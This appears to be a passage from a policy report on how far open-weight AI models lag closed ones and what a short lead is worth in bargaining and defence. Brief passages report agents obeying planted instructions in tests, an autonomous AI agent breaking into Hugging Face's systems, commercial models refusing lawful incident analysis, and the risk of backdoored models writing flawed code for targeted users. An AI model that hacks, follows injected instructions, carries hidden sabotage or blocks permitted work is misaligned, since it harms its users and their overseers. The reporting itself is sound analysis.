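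CAISI did give a lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing. It estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, such that the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converted the abilities into a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 260 days earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

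DeepSeek's published results suggested a much shorter lead. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only 78 and 50 days older. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro kept up in mathematics but fell behind on less widely available tasks. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software into other programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

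CAISI's results warrant some caution because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees CAISI, announced the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates". But for the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check that it was running the model correctly.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, tested models only on hacking. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those needing some technical background to those needing ten or more years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

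AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considered this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had only a few such networks. It estimated the overall lead at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. R1 came out in that period, but AISI did not say whether it tested R1.

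AISI warned that this narrowing does not predict how soon an open model will match the jump in hacking ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Results for Kimi K3 support the warning. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The leading models took full control of the program, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Yet on Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at its release.

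A later estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026, is no shorter. It puts open-weight models' lag in hacking at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index.

### Why the figures differ

GLM-5.2, published on 16 June 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters, because several groups compared it with closed models.

| Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
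|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 103 days |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 131 days |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 187 days |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 204 days |

The longest lag is about twice the shortest, for the same model on the same day.

Developers can train for public benchmarks, deliberately or because the questions end up in their training data, and this seems to inflate open models' scores in particular. Ihle and colleagues (2026), in *How far behind are open models*, measured the effect with about 110 comparisons from 17 benchmarks. They set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and timed how long an open model took to reach each one after a closed model had. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on those with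 private questions.

That difference may be overstated. People who run private tests often rent open models from outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Ihle and colleagues also noted that OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could have helped its models. They still suspected that the lag was even longer on real work than on private tests, because the large closed developers have more customers to learn from and focus relatively less on benchmarks, but they acknowledged that this was speculation.

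Release dates are the right ones for a customer who wants a substitute, but they are a poor guide to how far apart the laboratories were, because developers have models before they sell them. OpenAI published o1's scores 84 days before it released the full model, and announced o3 117 days before releasing it. R1 came out 46 days after the full release of o1, but 130 days after OpenAI published o1's scores. Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the public, so a method based on public models leaves it out. DeepSeek used an R1-series model to train V3, so it had a private reasoning model of some kind before 26 December, less than 105 days after o1-preview appeared.

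Some widely quoted gaps are differences in benchmark scores rather than in time. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by just 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. The 3% is the difference between DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score of 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and the 83.4 of Anthropic's best model. Scores tend to bunch near the top of a test, and the gap looks larger in points lost. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points, about 14% more than the 16.6 lost by Anthropic's. The ranking also depends on the test. According to IBTimes Australia's *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?*, V4.1 Flash scored 39.5 on another index, behind even one of Anthropic's small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, at 43.4.

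Converting a gap in points into months depends on how fast the leading models improve, and the result may differ from the lag between an open model and the first closed model to reach its score. Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points in 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models 259 days apart, more than twice Epoch's four-month lag. Both figures can be right, because the first closed model to reach an open model's score often beats it by several points. The lag is then short even though the best closed model is far ahead.

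Finally, capability tests such as AIME don't measure other qualities a buyer might care about, such as security. In 2025 CAISI tested the models as agents that could use software such as email, and inserted malicious instructions into their tasks. Agents running the May 2025 version of R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running the leading American models, so giving them access to a company's email was riskier.

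DeepSeek V4 Pro may be the better buy despite being five months behind. On the hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated an average cost of $0.28 for V4 Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5 at the developers' advertised prices.

### Whether R1 was unusually fast

Measured by release dates, R1's lag of 130 days was typical. It fell within the two to six months that Raschka found for several flagship open models, and was longer than the three-month average that Epoch measured in 2025. A lag of 46 days would be shorter than any on Raschka's list, but that figure is based only on the tests on which R1 did best.

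The best evidence that R1 caught up quickly comes from Ihle and colleagues, who found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has since grown on both public and private benchmarks. They put the lag between o1-preview and R1 at 4.3 months on the thresholds both models crossed. That lag is typical of public benchmarks in 2026 but about half the current lag on private ones. Some of their 2023 and 2024 scores came from the models' developers, so the early part of the trend is less reliable.

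Cloutier and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that a single trend is misleading because each benchmark suits the models of its time. A closed laboratory opens a gap with a new kind of model, and others close it once they have worked out the method. The researchers divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and found that open models caught up with the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the previous one. Three eras allow only two comparisons, so this is weak evidence of a trend. But their account explains why R1 surprised people. o1 was a new kind of model with a secret method, and even the shortest of Epoch's 2024 estimates of the lag was about five months. R1 arrived sooner, though Meta had needed only 71 days to match GPT-4o, a more familiar kind of model.

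R1 stood out much more for the attention it drew from new users of DeepSeek's app and from Nvidia's investors. Later Chinese models rarely attracted as many users. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but people downloaded it from Hugging Face only a tenth as often in its first month as they had R1. OpenAI's gpt-oss, however, had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1 had in its own.

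Alarm returned in July 2026 with Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American AI executives and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Open models had been closing some gaps on general benchmarks faster than that since the summer of 2024, but R1 made most people notice.

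## What a lead of a few months can buy

Suppose that on the day a developer finishes a new AI model, a government offers another country access to it in return for commitments on AI safety. The talks take 18 months, but four months in, somebody publishes a free model of similar ability. By the time the governments sign, the other country could have been using the free model for 14 months.

Eighteen months is a realistic length for talks between governments. The 20 American bilateral trade agreements analyzed by the Peterson Institute for International Economics took an average of a year and a half to negotiate and more than three and a half years to reach implementation (Hutt 2016, *With Brexit in mind, just how long do trade deals take*). Talks with Jordan took only four months, and those with Panama took more than three years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trade Deals Need More Than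 Ninety Days* puts the average trade negotiation at 917 days, or about 30 months.

Even at Jordan's pace of four months, a government that opened talks on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI began selling o1-preview, would have signed only eight days before DeepSeek published R1.

If the lag is L months and the talks take N months, the recipient has L − N months after signing before a free substitute appears. If N is greater than L, the substitute has already been available for N − L months at signing.

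| Lag | 4 months of talks | 18 months of talks | 30 months of talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI's average for early 2026) | 0 | −14 | −26 |
| 7 months (upper estimate for hacking) | +3 | −11 | −23 |
| 10 months (upper estimate on private benchmarks) | +6 | −8 | −20 |
| 22 months (Epoch AI's longest estimate in 2024) | +18 | +4 | −8 |

With talks of average length, only the 22-month lag leaves the recipient anything to pay for.

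The supplier can make a better offer by promising every new model as it appears. The talks then delay only the first delivery, and the recipient gets each later model about four months before a free equivalent exists, for as long as the agreement lasts. If the supplier releases a model every six months, the recipient is ahead of the free models for four months out of every six, and if it releases one at least every four months, the recipient is always ahead.

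A supplier that provides access continuously can also withdraw it if the recipient breaks its promises. But this punishment is mild, because the recipient can switch to a free model as good as the one it was using a few months earlier. It will therefore keep a promise only if it values the lead more than what the promise requires it to give up. A ministry that uses AI to draft letters would give up almost nothing for a four-month lead, but an agency that defends power stations against hackers might give up a lot.

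These results assume that the recipient cannot use the model during the talks. A government in a country that OpenAI served could have paid for o1, so it had no reason to offer concessions. The results also assume that the talks start only when the model is ready. Negotiators who started 16 months earlier would have two months of the lead left at signature, but they would be bargaining over a model whose abilities nobody yet knew.

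Trade agreements may also be a poor guide, since they cover thousands of products and often need a parliament's approval. Washington and Anthropic settled their June 2026 dispute in 18 days, though Anthropic was already subject to American law. An offer of standing supply depends on how quickly rivals keep publishing, and the length of the talks hardly matters. If rivals stopped publishing, the recipient's lead would grow by a month every month.

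### Whether denial speeds up substitutes

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the United States should not try to profit at all from withholding its best AI models. In their view, it cannot capture most of the economic gains from AI this way, and trying to do so shortens its lead. Their main evidence is that after three years of tightening chip controls, they write, the gap with China had narrowed, and Chinese developers had built cheaper technology and given it away.

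Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home. They expect controls on models to backfire too, because foreign customers who can lose access overnight will look for other suppliers. A ban on foreigners also affects the developers themselves, because up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) had similarly suggested, nine days after R1's release, that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that people who lose authorised access and have no supervised alternative turn to smugglers, offshore providers and their own computers. He cites a network that, according to the US Justice Department, smuggled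 at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips within eight months.

The weak point is causation, because a gap can narrow after a government imposes controls for reasons unrelated to them. Meta, an American company with free access to Nvidia's chips, matched GPT-4o in 71 days while OpenAI was selling that model widely, so open substitutes can appear quickly even when neither chips nor models are withheld. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the chip bans his company's main problem. Ihle and colleagues also found that the gap between open and closed models had grown since January 2025.

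Graylin and Rosenwasser report that after Washington approved limited exports of H200 chips, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying them, in order to create demand for Chinese chips. This could support either side. Perhaps Beijing had learned from earlier American bans not to rely on Nvidia. But it may also have wanted its own chip industry whatever Washington did, in which case denial did not cause the search for substitutes. There is much stronger evidence that exclusivity is short-lived than that denial makes it shorter.

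### The falling cost curve

Amodei agreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that any particular capability soon becomes cheap, but he did not think this threatened the leading companies. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold per year. He argued that companies use the savings to train better models, and spend as much as before or more.

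By his account, V3 was an ordinary point on this curve. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, and a year's progress would make a model of the same quality about four times cheaper. V3 was also weaker, which he estimated was worth another factor of two in training cost, so it could cost 4 × 2 = 8 times less than Sonnet and still be on trend. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3's $5.6 million was only about five times less.

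Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* reached a similar conclusion from a different estimate. It reported that better algorithms typically halve training costs every eight months, a factor of about 2.8 per year, and that better hardware reduces them further. On that basis, the final training run for a GPT-4-level model should have cost around $3 million by early 2025.

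Amodei explained R1 differently. He said reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that developers were spending very little on it, and raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Any company with a strong base model could therefore make a good reasoning model. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for R1 fits this account. But Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point" that would end as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. A supplier who shared his view would regard o1 as a capability that was bound to become cheap, and would use later models as leverage in bargaining.

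One reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Amodei was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark considered much more important than R1. The question is fair, because every other developer could learn a simple method that worked from R1-Zero.

Amodei's forecast has held up only in part. Several Chinese companies and Amazon had published strong reasoning models by the end of 2026, so the ability to make one had not become confined to a few very rich developers. His cost curve also implies longer lags than most researchers have measured. If costs fall fourfold per year, a follower that spends 1/k as much as the leader on training reaches the leader's level after

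12 × ln(k) / ln(4) months.

That gives a lag of about 20 months for a follower spending a tenth as much as the leader, and nine and a half months for one spending a third as much. A lag of four months would require 63% of the leader's spending. If Chinese developers spent much less than that, they must have had other advantages, such as published methods, distillation, or benchmarks that overstate their models' abilities. These figures depend heavily on Amodei's guess of fourfold, but his argument about rising costs does not explain why those other advantages should disappear.

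*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) questions how much a leader gains by spending more. In its model, even drastic differences in computing investment lead to only modest differences on important measures of capability. The paper predicts that if current trends continue, access to powerful models will become about as common as owning a computer. On that view, even a supplier with a permanent lead could have little to sell.

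A small gap on a general measure can still be decisive for a particular task. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind on a general index, but far behind the leading American models at hacking. Amodei's argument is strongest for abilities like this, where a model slightly worse than the best may be useless to buyers.

### Computing power as leverage

Just Security accepted that DeepSeek's gains were in line with the trend, but argued that these gains made computing power more valuable. A laboratory with tens of thousands of chips can apply the same efficient methods to a much larger model. Reasoning models also perform better when they run longer on a problem. If companies come to use AI systems like employees, their computing power could determine how many they can run and how skilled each one is.

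A government that has downloaded a free model may therefore still depend on a foreign supplier. The 2026 open-weight models are also larger than R1. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. At $3 per chip per hour, the typical price when R1 came out, renting 64 chips would cost about $140,000 a month, eight times as much as renting an eight-chip machine for R1.

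Few countries have large stocks of such chips. Gomes cites a 2024 survey of public cloud services that found GPUs available in only 30 countries. China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. According to Epoch AI's data, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China has about 15%.

Chips are also harder to replace than models. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, discussed a reported sale of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's next-generation chips to the United Arab Emirates. She agreed with the interviewer that China could not make the chips, although American companies argue that China would make the same offer if Washington blocked the sale.

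However, the computing power needed for a given task keeps falling. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Epoch AI estimates that prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the task. A country that wants one withheld ability can therefore expect to need fewer chips each year. A supplier of computing power has more lasting leverage over customers who want to run many copies of the newest models.

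Gomes doubts that cheaper use of AI makes countries independent. A government that can run somebody else's model cheaply still cannot train its own, and if it chooses a foreign API for its low price, it depends on the company that provides it. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) left open whether American-controlled chips would stay scarce. It predicted shortages through 2026 but cited Huawei's chips and Amazon's own designs as early signs of relief. Only Huawei's chips would weaken Washington's position, since Amazon is American.

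A supplier keeps more control by renting out chips than by selling them. It can't easily take back chips it has sold, though it can refuse to sell the next generation. If it rents out chips in its own data centres, it can end the service at once. AI developers face the same choice between handing over weights and selling API access, but a rival can undermine their control by publishing its own model's weights online, which it can't do with a data centre.

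### Time to prepare defences

Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should treat the delay before the best models' capabilities become widely available as an "adaptation buffer". During this delay, governments know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

Toner distinguishes two goals that people often confuse. One is to limit how many countries can build the most advanced AI at any given time, which someone can try to do by controlling the largest computing clusters. The other is to keep terrorists from getting help with a smallpox virus, which requires restricting a fixed level of ability, and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. She compares this to a nuclear bomb needing less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a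 large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

The preparations she has in mind need not involve AI. Governments could train the operators of power grids and water systems, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, or plan how to recover from a large cyberattack. She offers these as illustrations because she is not an expert in either field. Governments could also gain time by delaying open releases somewhat or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. *Meek Models* likewise describes a "governance window" in which trusted organisations can gain experience with powerful models and design safety procedures before everyone has them. Anthropic tried to use such a period by restricting Mythos Preview to selected defenders.

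Toner thinks the time may still be too short to prevent catastrophic attacks if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once, or if the operators of critical systems take too long to change their practices.

Commey asks who has to wait when a developer withholds a model. Criminal groups and foreign intelligence services may steal it, distill it or find a substitute abroad. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may have none of these options, so withholding the model could delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

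The model gives each group a constant chance per year, λ, of obtaining an adequate substitute, so the average wait is 1/λ years. In the main example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. The total time for which a group has the capability, with later years counting for less, is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

where ρ is the discount rate. With Commey's rate of 0.35, this comes to 2.09 years for the attackers and 1.90 for the defenders. Withholding gives attackers this kind of advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

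It can still be the right choice. Publishing the weights would also help less skilled attackers who could not have found a substitute, and nobody can recall the copies. Commey therefore compares four policies by their total benefits and harms:

- permanent supervised access;
- early access for selected defenders, followed by open release;
- immediate release of weights with safeguards;
- immediate release with minimal restrictions.

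In the main example, early access for defenders does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Commey also compared the options under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanent supervision in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%.

Commey chose the values to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. The share for permanent supervision ranged from 7.7% to 32.3%, depending on how widely Commey let the assumptions vary. Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders obtain substitutes independently, but R1 reached everyone on the same day. If most substitutes arrive as public downloads, the difference between the two waiting times may be small, and withholding gives attackers less of an advantage than in Commey's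 example.

A formula for early access is more useful for judging a lead of a few months. If defenders put protection in place at a rate of μ per year and the capability becomes public after τ years, the chance that a typical defender finishes before attackers have it is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's main example sets μ at 2.5, which means the defender takes just under five months on average to finish. With λ at 0.95 for the attackers, a four-month lead gives the defender about a 50% chance of finishing in time. An unlimited lead would raise this only to 72%, because attackers may find a substitute first. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), a one-year lead gives only an 11% chance. Four months can therefore be useful to defenders who are ready to act, though it is too short for most diplomacy.

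### Supervised use after somebody publishes the weights

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three things a leading country could share: resources for developing AI, access to AI systems, and profits. Many bargaining proposals favour access, because the supplier can let another country use a model under supervision without handing over the underlying capability.

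A recipient with no alternative will accept this if the answers are worth more than the concessions and the inconvenience of supervision. Once somebody publishes the weights of a similar model, it can compare the offer with running that model itself. It should accept only if

concessions + cost of supervision < extra value of the supplier's model + cost of running the free one.

o1 lost almost all its extra value for competition mathematics on the day DeepSeek published R1. A recipient with computers that could run R1 had little reason to accept supervision, let alone make concessions, to use o1 for mathematics. OpenAI still had something to offer in areas where o1 remained better, such as factual questions.

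People who want to do what a supplier forbids have the most reason to avoid its supervision, so they are the first to leave its service. *Unleashing AI for Peace*, from the Arms Control Association, warns that developers can no longer detect people who use a locally run model to seek weapons of mass destruction. The supplier can still supervise its remaining customers, but most of them were probably harmless to begin with.

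The analogy with nuclear fuel, which Ho and colleagues drew on in 2023, fails here. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* observes that governments could partly enforce nuclear nonproliferation because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. A state that rejects the terms for supervised AI may only need to download a file, while one that rejects the terms of the international fuel bank must still find and enrich uranium.

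Supervision can also drive away people with legitimate purposes. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI later said the main cause was one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. According to Commey, Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the records away from outside companies.

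This was a single case, and Hugging Face did not name the models that had refused. Still, the company had an urgent and lawful need, and the free model served it better than the supervised ones. Commey suggests that suppliers create an emergency mode for identified responders, with isolated workspaces, secure logs and a later review. Supervised use would then be less of a burden on customers, so suppliers could keep them with a smaller technical lead.

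### Conditions for a rapid loss of value

A withheld model loses its bargaining value quickly only if a rival can match it, the rival is willing to publish the weights, and the recipient has the hardware to run them. DeepSeek's release of R1 met all three conditions, but the cases of 2026 did not fully meet them.

| Withheld capability | Capable rival | Published weights | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|
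| o1's reasoning | DeepSeek, within 130 days of o1-preview | R1, under the MIT License | One large server, or a consumer graphics card for a small distilled model |
| Fable 5's general ability | Moonshot, within 148 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro | At least 64 chips for the earlier Kimi K3 |
| Hacking ability of the leading closed models | No open-weight developer in the 2026 tests | None at the same level | Unknown |

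Whether a capable rival exists depends partly on what is withheld. In July 2025, AI Frontiers argued that the gap between the best closed models and their followers would largely determine how much leverage the United States had over advanced economies without leading models of their own, such as Japan, India and Canada. The United States could demand more for access as the gap widened, but secrecy would become pointless if the gap narrowed. A supplier could also try to bring its rival into the agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, suggests that if leading states such as the United States and China adopted similar terms, other states would have a powerful incentive to sign because they could not get the most advanced models elsewhere.

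Hardware is a smaller obstacle for a government than for a hospital, since most governments could afford to rent 64 chips. But a government that rents them abroad replaces one foreign supplier with another. It also has to trust the weights. Just Security warned that a developer could train a model to write secure code for most users but insert flaws for particular organisations, and that safety testing might not find this. It said Washington should keep Chinese open models out of critical American systems. A foreign ministry with the same worry may prefer a supervised American model to a free Chinese one, even if they are equally capable.

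Willingness to publish can disappear faster than the other two conditions. Commey notes that companies may release weights to win users, set a technical standard or make a competitor's product cheap; those motives may not last. AI Frontiers suggested that serious misuse might force even China to publish less, but said China was still too far behind in chips and models to restrict its exports. Fifteen months later, Beijing drafted licensing rules for China's most advanced models.

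If Beijing used those rules to stop publication, developers elsewhere would still provide some competition. According to Raschka's figures for early December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was nearly six months behind the best closed models, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. Losing Chinese releases would therefore have roughly doubled the wait for a free substitute, though even six months is much shorter than the average trade negotiation.
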